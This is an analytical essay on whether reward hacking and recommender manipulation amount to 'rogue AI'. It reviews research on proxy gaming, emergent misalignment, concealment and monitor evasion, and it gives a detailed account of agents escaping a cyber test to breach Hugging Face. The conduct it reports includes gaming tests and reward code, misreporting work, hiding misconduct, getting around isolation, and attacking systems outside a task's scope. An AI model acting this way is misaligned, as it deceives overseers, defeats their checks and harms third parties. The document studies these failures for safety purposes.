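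Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to keep to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among the roughly 1,200 who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and made political opinions more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Those who switched were, for instance, 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The switch had no significant effect on party loyalty or on hostility between the parties.

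Switching the algorithm off did not produce the opposite change. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after it was switched off. This may explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, tried to improve the feeds. For six months, it assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to either their usual feed or one of five alternative rankings, which promoted things like constructive posts or news from credible sources. Together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. People with the alternative rankings spent slightly less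 time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being didn't change.

A change meant to reduce hostility on X increased the time people spent on the site, at least among those using desktop computers, so the existing ranking was not maximising time spent.

None of these experiments found that a feed turned ordinary users into extremists, but this doesn't refute Hendrycks and colleagues, who say only that it happens sometimes. If a platform with two billion users led one in 100,000 of them into a conspiracy theory, it would affect 20,000 people, and an experiment on 9,386 users would probably miss it. But rare harm is also hard to attribute to a ranker, because some of those people would have found the theory anyway.

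### Learning to change the user

A recommender that only serves users' existing tastes is limited by those tastes. The strongest argument for including recommenders under rogue AI is that one might learn to change what users like.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system judged on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve either by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. Designers normally want only better predictions, but both raise the accuracy figure.

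Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and otherwise hidden. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. A myopic recommender may have an incentive to change its users that remains hidden, because its training never rewards a recommendation for making those users easier to predict later.

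The researchers tested this with a game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. A program that defects gains half a point in the current round but loses a full point in the next. Always defecting therefore averages minus half a point per round, while always cooperating averages zero. They wanted a program that considered only the current round, so it passed the test if it defected.

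Ordinary myopic learners passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, many learners began to cooperate, although each was still training only on its immediate reward. Cooperating made a learner's next round easier, so learners that happened to cooperate scored well and the procedure copied them. Some learners cooperated even without population-based training. In three of five runs of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Its current choices tended to match its previous ones, so it attributed the benefits of earlier cooperation to its current cooperation.

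This makes it harder to distinguish rankers that predict from recommenders that plan. An engineer might train a myopic ranker, let an automated procedure choose among many versions by their results, and end up with one that gets better results by changing its users, even though nobody altered the stated objective.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing a simulated reader an article increased their interest in that topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. The extra change appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60 percent, which fits the idea that stronger optimisers find more ways to game a proxy. One remedy, rotating learners among copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own influence, worked in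 the simple game but not in the news simulation. The researchers stress that they built the changes in readers into the simulation. They showed that the choice of training method could increase those changes.

Carroll and colleagues examined long-horizon recommenders more directly. They represented each simulated user's taste as a direction, and users engaged more with items that pointed the same way. Users' tastes shifted as they saw more items. They scored each recommender's choices twice, once by users' tastes at the time and once by their initial tastes.

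| Recommender | Engagement by current tastes | Value by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-horizon, penalised for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by pushing users' tastes towards one region. Its recommendations were worth almost nothing when judged by users' original tastes. The myopic recommender shifted tastes the same way but less strongly. Penalising shifts from users' original tastes, and from the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations, largely prevented the damage but reduced engagement somewhat.

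A shift of this kind would be hard to detect from surveys. Suppose a user who once rated items like A at 2 rates them at 8 after a year of seeing them. The ranker now looks excellent on both minutes and reported value, but the rating improved because the user changed. This makes preference shifting more troubling than the boat's circling, which anyone could see was wrong.

The simulation was designed so that such shifts in users' tastes would increase engagement. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage, and users tended to adopt tastes that the available items would satisfy. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation would not increase engagement in this way in every real setting. They wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

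### What working platforms have shown

Researchers have now observed parts of the process on real platforms. Gauthier and colleagues showed that a deployed ranker can change users' political opinions and the accounts they follow, and that some of the change remains after the ranker is switched off. But they didn't test whether the new opinions made users easier to engage, or whether training had favoured the ranker for that reason.

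*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a feedback loop in a large randomised field experiment. A platform ran a temporary content moderation campaign intended to promote social good. The recommender learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and changed the mix of content in their feeds, and engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. The campaign started this loop by changing people's behaviour, whereas a recommender that shifted preferences by design, or because training had rewarded it for doing so, would start the process itself.

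To test for that, a company could randomly assign users to a myopic or a long-horizon recommender drawing on the same content. It would measure their tastes before and after, preferably by letting everyone choose from the same random selection. If the long-horizon group moved further towards tastes that produce more engagement, the incentive would be a likely cause. None of the field experiments above made this comparison, so the evidence for learned preference shifting still comes from simulations.

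A positive result would not settle whose goal the system had missed. A company might be alarmed to find its recommender reshaping people's tastes, or it might keep the system running because of its engagement figures.

### How much agency a recommender has

The health-cost algorithm gamed a proxy without acting as an agent in any ordinary sense. Agency is harder to rule out for recommenders. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) treat agency as a matter of degree and name four features that tend to increase it, especially in combination. Recommenders fit these features only in part.

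| Feature | Myopic ranker | Long-horizon recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification: reaching a goal without instructions on how | High, since nobody lists which posts to show | High |
| Directness of impact: affecting the world without human mediation | High, since nobody approves each feed | High |
| Goal-directedness: acting as if built for a measurable objective | High, for predicted engagement | High, for engagement over time |
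| Long-term planning: making decisions that depend on one another over time | Low | Higher |

Even a myopic ranker has more agency on this scale than a factory robot, which can work for a long time without an operator but only within a narrow routine. Chan and colleagues say such robots are autonomous but lack agency. They also cite Krueger's work to argue that a predictive algorithm gains agency if its training leads it to shift users' interests. The algorithm would be increasing engagement by changing users' tastes, a method nobody requested, which comes close to the subgoals in Bengio's definition of autonomy.

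A recommender influences the world beyond the screen indirectly. It selects what to show people, but its influence depends on their decisions about what to read and whom to follow. An agent with access to a company's computers, by contrast, can delete a database by itself.

Chan and colleagues insist that attributing agency to a system does not shift responsibility away from the people behind it. Calling a recommender rogue suggests that its owner has lost control, when the owner may have chosen the weights and liked the results. The owner can also usually change the recommender, as YouTube did in 2019 and X did when it offered users a chronological feed. Today's recommenders are therefore not rogue in the strict sense of being outside their owners' control, even where they score highly for agency and do real harm.

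However, having control over a recommender doesn't mean being able to undo its effects. People in Gauthier's experiment who switched off X's algorithm got a different feed at once, but still followed the accounts it had led them to.

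## Whether reward hacking develops into deception and resistance to oversight

Recommenders do nothing to stop their owners from changing them. The continuity argument becomes more alarming if systems that game a proxy also learn to deceive the people who oversee them, or to resist correction. This fear combines three claims: that reward hacking grows with capability, that more capable systems hack knowingly, and that a system that learns to hack also picks up other misconduct. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a system could hack constantly with no information that people object, or hack knowingly and behave well in every other way.

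### Growth with capability

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the claim about growth using four simulated environments: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards, trained policies of different sizes on them, and scored the policies by the intended reward.

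In one traffic simulation, the policy controlled a car joining a motorway. The aim was to keep journeys short, but the faulty reward measured average speed. Smaller policies merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger policies stopped the car before it could join. This let the motorway traffic flow freely and raised the average speed, but the stopped car made no progress on its journey.

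Larger policies earned less true reward under five of the nine faulty rewards. In four of those cases the drop was sudden, because the policy began to behave differently at a certain size. A developer extrapolating from the smaller policies would not have predicted the drop.

The other four rewards did not do this damage. When Pan and colleagues rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger policies generally flew better and earned more points in the ordinary game. One of the five failures is debatable. In the COVID simulation, larger policies imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average. This counted as a failure only because the true reward penalized political backlash, on the theory that people resent restrictions when few people seem ill.

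Language models now reward hack too, mostly on coding tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, describes models that tampered with the code scoring them or looked for the answers instead of solving the problem. The models earned no reward for their scores on these tests, so METR thinks they learned to cheat in training and kept doing it.

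OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it hacked in every run of one task. METR suggests the difference may be because the model could see the whole scoring program in the second set, though those tasks may also have been harder. With so much variation between tests, a single figure is a poor measure of how often a model hacks.

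METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. Its estimate of the model's capability depended heavily on how it treated the cheating. METR measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When it discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

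A model that cheats without getting caught looks more capable than it is, so a plot of reward hacking against capability could show the two rising together even if they were unrelated.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found no clear sign that more capable models cheated more often on cybersecurity tasks. The models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment by hacking within set rules. All five models sometimes tried to break the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1 percent. However, AISI used another language model to detect the cheating, and treats its rates as lower bounds. More capable models might have cheated in ways that the detector missed.

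AISI's result is compatible with Pan's. Pan and colleagues held each faulty reward fixed while they made the policy more capable, whereas AI companies change the training along with the model. AISI concludes that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is. So the continuity argument's premise about stronger optimisers could be true for any fixed objective and still not predict which of next year's models will cheat most.

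A fixed set of tasks may also hide growth in misbehaviour. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from an AI safety organisation, suggests that models misbehave most on tasks near the limit of their ability. The same tasks get easier for each new model, so cheating could decline on them while remaining just as common on harder ones.

Cheating can become more dangerous as models become more capable, even if they don't cheat more often. A configuration error made one of AISI's tasks impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against weaker security. A less capable model might have been just as likely to cheat but unable to try anything so serious.

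### What models know about their own hacking

The boat's policy had no information about what its designers wanted. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a more worrying case, called situationally aware reward hacking. A policy is situationally aware to the extent that it can use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, such as how people are training it and how they will react to its behavior. Such a policy could behave as intended most of the time and exploit flaws in its reward only where it predicts that nobody will notice.

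In situationally aware hacking, a model knows that a hack is unwanted, and its behaviour also depends on whether it expects to be caught. A model that only knew the hack was unwanted could still do it openly.

Behaving well only during tests doesn't prove that a system makes such predictions. Ngo and colleagues mention an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The organisms came to stop an unwanted behaviour while researchers were evaluating them and resume it afterwards. They didn't need to understand what a test was, because selection had favoured those that responded to the signs of one.

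METR tested whether o3 could recognize that its hacks went against the user's intentions by asking it about its plans. In one case, o3 had planned to take the scoring program's answer instead of working one out. METR asked ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably said that its hacks were in line with what the user wanted.

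Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference on one task. METR ran the model 20 times with each of several extra instructions, and it planned to hack in most runs even when told to solve the task as intended or not to cheat. It still hacked in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences. METR knew of only one case of a person hacking its tasks in a similar way, although it paid people more for higher scores.

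The ten answers show that o3 could recognise the plan as unwanted when asked, but not that this recognition influenced o3 while it was making the plan. Someone who cuts a corner out of habit might also admit afterwards that it was wrong. The failed instructions are stronger evidence, because o3 had them before it started. OpenAI also shared samples of o3's written reasoning, and METR confirmed that the samples its classifier had flagged contained reasoning about hacking. But METR accepts that models might treat some tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

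The evidence from later models is less consistent. When AISI asked models about their conduct, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some seem to have misunderstood the rules. Many cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, but AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it. A denial alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is being deceptive or is mistaken.

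OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as capabilities training went on. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. It is consistent with the development of situationally aware hacking, but a model can reason about its grader without changing its behavior.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct test, which gives models contrasting beliefs about what graders want. For example, one copy of a model might believe that graders prefer short answers, and another that they prefer long ones. If the first copy writes briefly and the second at length, the belief is influencing their behaviour, even if neither copy mentions it.

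### From hacking to other misconduct

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic gave an early demonstration of reward gaming spreading to a new setting in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a language model in a series of settings where it could game its reward in increasingly serious ways, from agreeing with users' political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then put the model in a new setting where it could change the code that calculated its reward.

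The model changed the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also altered tests in a way that hid the change. A model without this training never changed the code in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to flatter users made the tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. The earlier behavior did spread to tampering, but very rarely, and the researchers had designed the series of tasks to encourage it.

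In *School of Reward Hacks*, Mia Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested whether learning trivial hacks could lead to worse behavior. They trained models on about a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the assessment of small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem. The models then gamed unfamiliar tasks, including some where the gaming was more serious. Some of them, including GPT-4.1, also misbehaved in unrelated ways, for example by giving dangerous advice or trying to evade shutdown. But these models had learned by imitating written examples, which may have different effects from discovering hacks through trial and error.

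Researchers call this wider spread emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which a model trained to write insecure code began praising Nazis and lying about facts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, reports that reward hacking on real coding problems led to deceptive behaviour.

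The best-known result comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), which used coding tasks from the company's own model training. Anthropic first taught a model about some hacks, either in its instructions or through invented documents, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where the hacks worked. The model learned to hack and then misbehaved on unrelated tests, which covered conduct such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious people.

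Outsiders can't repeat this experiment exactly because they don't have Anthropic's tasks or models, but Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reproduced it at AISI with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one version, the instructions described the hacks and told the model not to use them. In the other, the model first trained on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described the hacks. All four models learned to hack in the first version, but only two did in the second.

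Golechha and colleagues then measured wider misconduct with six tests and averaged the results. In the version with instructions, the four runs with the most serious misconduct averaged between 4.0 and 6.4 percent. In the version with documents, the runs that learned to hack averaged between 5.7 and 12.8 percent.

Most of the increase came from a test of whether a model would frame a colleague. The model that averaged 12.8 percent failed this test 65 percent of the time and averaged about 2.4 percent on the other five tests. Its comparison model, which was trained the same way but with the hacks disabled, had also drifted slightly towards misconduct.

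The documents may also have been partly responsible, since they raised the scores of two models before any training on hackable tasks. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with the instructions, three models misbehaved more than before, but the fourth misbehaved significantly less. They conclude that their training consistently produced hacking but only sometimes produced wider misconduct.

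Another team found almost no spread from reward hacking to wider misconduct. It trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wider variety of hackable coding tasks without telling them that any hacks existed. Both models learned to hack, and they also hacked more on some unfamiliar tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Yet both scored close to zero on Anthropic's tests of wider misconduct, apart from one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training. Wider misconduct still did not appear when the team added stern instructions never to hack, which the models broke.

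Learning some exploits doesn't always lead a model even to use others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that after training on some exploits, models from the GPT-OSS family used unfamiliar ones more often whether or not they were prompted to hack, while Qwen models did so only when explicitly prompted to.

Reward hacking can lead to broader misconduct, but often it doesn't, and nobody yet knows why. The difference may come from the models or from how they learned about the hacks. Training on a few hacks that always work might teach a model something different from training on many. Experiments that produced no broader misconduct may also have gone unpublished, which would make such misconduct look more typical than it is.

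### When training permits hacking

Anthropic also tried telling its model during training that hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still hacked, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared.

One explanation is that a model learns from what an action implies about the assistant taking it, as well as from the reward. An untrustworthy assistant would break a rule to get a high score, so rewarding a model for doing this may make it more like such an assistant in other ways. Using a permitted shortcut doesn't imply that the assistant is untrustworthy, much as people can bluff at poker without becoming liars elsewhere.

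The faulty scoring and the hacking were present in both cases, but the misconduct appeared mostly in one. Gaming a proxy was therefore not enough to make the model misbehave more widely, which is an argument for keeping proxy gaming out of the category of rogue AI.

A defender of the continuity argument can correctly reply that developers usually don't want hacking and models can detect this, so the version of the experiment without permission is closer to what happens by default. In that version, learning to hack did lead to worse behaviour. Hacking can be part of the cause even if it has this effect only when it isn't permitted. The experiment therefore supports treating proxy gaming as a possible cause of rogue behaviour, but gives little support to treating it as an instance of rogue behaviour.

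It is uncertain how well the remedy works elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues trained a model with six versions of the instructions, some of which permitted hacking and others forbade it. The model learned to hack under all six, but the effect on wider misconduct was less clear than in Anthropic's experiment.

Dubiński and colleagues trained models on examples of bad behaviour, such as obvious lies, with an instruction that presented the behaviour as acceptable. They found that such an instruction can hide misconduct without removing it. The models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained a statement similar in form to the training instruction, sometimes even when the statement had the opposite meaning.

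Mixing harmful training examples with good ones had the same weakness. In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes containing poison. It gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were insecure code. The model almost never misbehaved on standard questions, but it misbehaved 22.3 percent of the time when asked to answer in a programming format.

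These experiments trained models to imitate bad examples rather than using reinforcement learning on hackable tasks. Dubiński and colleagues also found less hidden misconduct, though still some, when the training examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, which is closer to Anthropic's method.

A model like this behaves well on tests and badly elsewhere, and the difference seems to come from the wording of the prompt. This can look like deception, but nothing in these experiments suggests that the model was trying to fool a tester. The danger to users would be the same either way, but a developer might find the misconduct just by testing with more varied prompts. Misconduct that a model was deliberately hiding would be much harder to find.

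### Concealment

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol contains more direct evidence of concealment. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. The model had also tried to deceive people or get around restrictions at a higher rate. OpenAI had the right to review METR's text before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

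METR found these incidents partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and disclosed the misconduct, which suggested that the company would also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR would be more worried if future models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it hacking, the penalty discourages hacking but also favours hacks that the monitor misses. A fall in detected hacking could therefore come from better behaviour or from better concealment. In its 2025 report, METR cites experiments in which strong pressure of this kind led models to evade the monitor instead of giving up hacking. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and then fixing them, without punishing the model.

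Evaluators cannot distinguish better behaviour from concealment just by counting the hacks they catch. They would also want to know, for example, whether the developer had trained the model against the same monitor that now detects no hacks. METR says a conventional pre-release test cannot settle the question, because answering it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a wider assessment, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people knowing. Such a deployment would be much closer to rogue AI in the strict sense than cheating on a coding test is, though it might not be able to cause a catastrophe.

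### Accidents or a wrong goal

A system that undermines its overseers for the sake of a wrong goal has to pursue that goal fairly consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated how consistent AI models' errors are. They generally gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the model's error that comes from variance.

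Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 7 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9, so its incoherence is 1. Both models have the same total error, but only the first is always wrong in the same direction.

Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on scientific questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Even among attempts at the same question, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones, though about as accurate.

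Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, bias (consistent error) fell much faster than variance (inconsistent error). The models seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

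Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would weaken the picture of a rogue AI patiently working against people. But incoherence is the share of a model's error that is inconsistent, so it can rise even while consistent and inconsistent errors both fall. Even a low share of consistent error could cause a disaster if the system had a great deal of power.

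More importantly, the experiments provide little evidence about proxy gaming, because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks whose scoring they thought matched what people wanted. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. They worry that if the objective is badly specified, the second kind will cause most of the errors of capable models as other errors shrink. The boat circled because its objective departed from what people intended, so making its behaviour more consistent would not have helped.

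How consistent a model's behaviour looks also depends on whether an observer compares its methods or its aims. The models in AISI's tests often tried several ways of cheating, sometimes in a single run, but all the attempts were aimed at finding the hidden string.

A Redwood Research essay, based mainly on one researcher's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes misconduct that is neither random nor the pursuit of a clear goal. On difficult tasks, these models often oversold their results, played down problems, or claimed to have finished when they hadn't. In one case, a model built a set of questions that gave away part of the information needed to answer them. It showed the researcher a sample without mentioning the flaw, but identified it immediately when asked whether there were any issues.

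The essay calls this apparent-success-seeking, a tendency to make work look successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. It suggests that training rewarded a patchwork of habits on tasks that were hard to check, and it does not describe the result as a coherent misaligned goal or intentional sabotage. In Hägele's terms, this would be bias, because the errors lean towards whatever makes the work look good, but there would be no plan behind it.

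This tendency can still undermine oversight. Other AI models that reviewed the work sometimes accepted misleading accounts of it, even when the researcher had told them to look for the kind of cheating involved. No model needed to intend this, because if training gave the most reward to write-ups that persuaded a grader, a model would learn to write persuasively whether or not the work was sound.

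The essay acknowledges that the researcher often set the models unusually hard tasks, left them to work alone for long periods, and had no systematic comparison with ordinary use. It gives a 70 percent chance that these particular problems will be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45 percent chance that they will almost vanish. It predicts that similar problems will persist on work that even experts find hard to judge, including much of the research needed to make AI safe.

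It also describes how apparent-success-seeking might lead to a takeover. If developers reward models for results over longer periods, models might learn to tamper with whatever people will later use to judge those results, and a sufficiently capable model might do best by taking control of the judging. Companies may also favour training methods whose models behave well in use, even if those models still hack during training. Both a model secretly trying to gain power and a model that had learned to hack only in training would pass that selection.

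## Whether an AI can go rogue while pursuing the goal it was given: the Hugging Face intrusion

The cheating that METR and AISI recorded in their evaluations mostly stayed inside the tests. In July 2026, AI agents built on two OpenAI models got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many headlines said the agents had gone rogue. Several experts objected that the agents couldn't have, because they were still pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them.

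### What happened

The fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published in late August. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days for the METR investigation. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could remove non-public information from their text.

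OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it turned off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work in its products. It also left out its products' standing instructions and automatic reviewer. The main remaining protection was isolation. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the open internet and apart from one another.

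Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of them had never been solved by any model. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and from 8 July they left one another messages on a shared service inside OpenAI's network. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed there.

According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

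Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym or a similar test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

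Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked it to its own agents only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about its internal systems. It had missed earlier signs. Agents in training had improvised a message board in May, and on 27 June a security alert led staff to another one in an ExploitGym run, but they decided not to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI wiped that board, fixed the flaw behind the agents' access and restarted the tests. New agents set up another board the next day.

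### What the agents were looking for

Early press reports said the agents wanted the answers to the test. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, wrote that they had decided the easiest way to score well was to break into the company that held the answers. The Decoder wrote that they had gone "to steal solutions". A week after Nolan's article, Fortune (2026) added that the models might not have considered this cheating.

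METR gives a different account of the motive. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found how to generate the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the automated scorer to check how they got the flag. So they began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped that Hugging Face's systems would hold clues about how it worked.

METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The main motive was to understand or reach the scorer for about 60 of them, and to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts for about 30. Most agents had both interests, with 97 showing some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records. METR had no time to check these labels in detail. The early reports were therefore wrong about the emphasis but not entirely wrong about the motive.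 OpenAI's own report still says that the agents were looking for solutions.

The agents were trying to defeat a check that did not exist. OpenAI's scorer never examined how an agent obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had generated. They did far more damage trying to get past the stricter check they had wrongly inferred than they would have done by gaming the actual one. Closing a loophole, or appearing to, may therefore lead a persistent system to do something worse than the original cheat.

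METR's conclusions about motive rest on the agents' written reasoning. There was far too much of it for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the records. METR says the model made errors, tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reviewing, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing.

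### Objections to calling the agents rogue

In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, denied that the system had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He added that it had done so by cheating. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor at Loughborough University, took a similar view in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*. He compared OpenAI to someone who asks a dog to fetch a ball but leaves the garden gate open. The dog will go to the park down the road if the easiest ball to find is there, and its owner has underestimated how literally it would take the task.

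Buckley thought the word "rogue" risked attributing motives to the models that nobody had shown they had. He blamed people for building a test that rewarded success, relaxing the usual controls and underestimating the models. Daniel Hulme, who runs the AI safety company Conscium, went further in the same article and said models have no intent, only the goals people train them with.

Two other critics focused on OpenAI's carelessness. The computer scientist Cal Newport, writing before the August reports, argued that ExploitGym exists to test whether AI systems can get around restrictions and break into servers, so it was no surprise when they did. Eryk Salvaggio, who had read the reports, pointed to the missing safeguards, the impossible tasks and the weak isolation in *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests. He worries that talk of rogue AI hides the decisions of the people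 who built and ran the system.

Salvaggio overstates when he writes that OpenAI turned off all of the model's safety mechanisms. OpenAI had removed several but left its network controls in place, and the agents broke through them. He is right, however, that 1,200 agents are not 1,200 different AI systems. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, so the fact that 700 agents decided to join the attack is much weaker evidence about AI in general than if 700 different models had done so.

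OpenAI's own report supports the charge of carelessness, since it describes the impossible tasks and the alert that staff didn't act on. But an AI can be out of its developer's control even when the developer is to blame, so OpenAI's carelessness doesn't settle whether to call the agents rogue.

Newport's argument has a similar gap. ExploitGym tests whether an agent can break into the software that a task assigns to it, not whether it will attack a company unrelated to the task. Breaking into such a company to find the answers would still be alarming, even though the test involves hacking.

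### Whether the agents did what they were told

Woodward's defence works only if OpenAI's instructions amounted to "get the flag by any means". METR reports that OpenAI instead made clear that an agent should use only the specified flaw, and warned that other approaches would fail. The agents were still trying to pass the test, but they were not doing the task OpenAI had described.

The agents also had information that the attack was off limits. METR scanned between 10 and 30 transcripts for evidence of this and found many agents acknowledging in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.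 This contradicts Fortune's early suggestion that the models might not have seen their behaviour as cheating.

A few agents acted on the prohibition. One described the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another kept its stolen access but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to a private dataset, because it regarded this as manipulating a real person. Such scruples rarely limited what agents did, but they show that the models could recognise a boundary and stop at it. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

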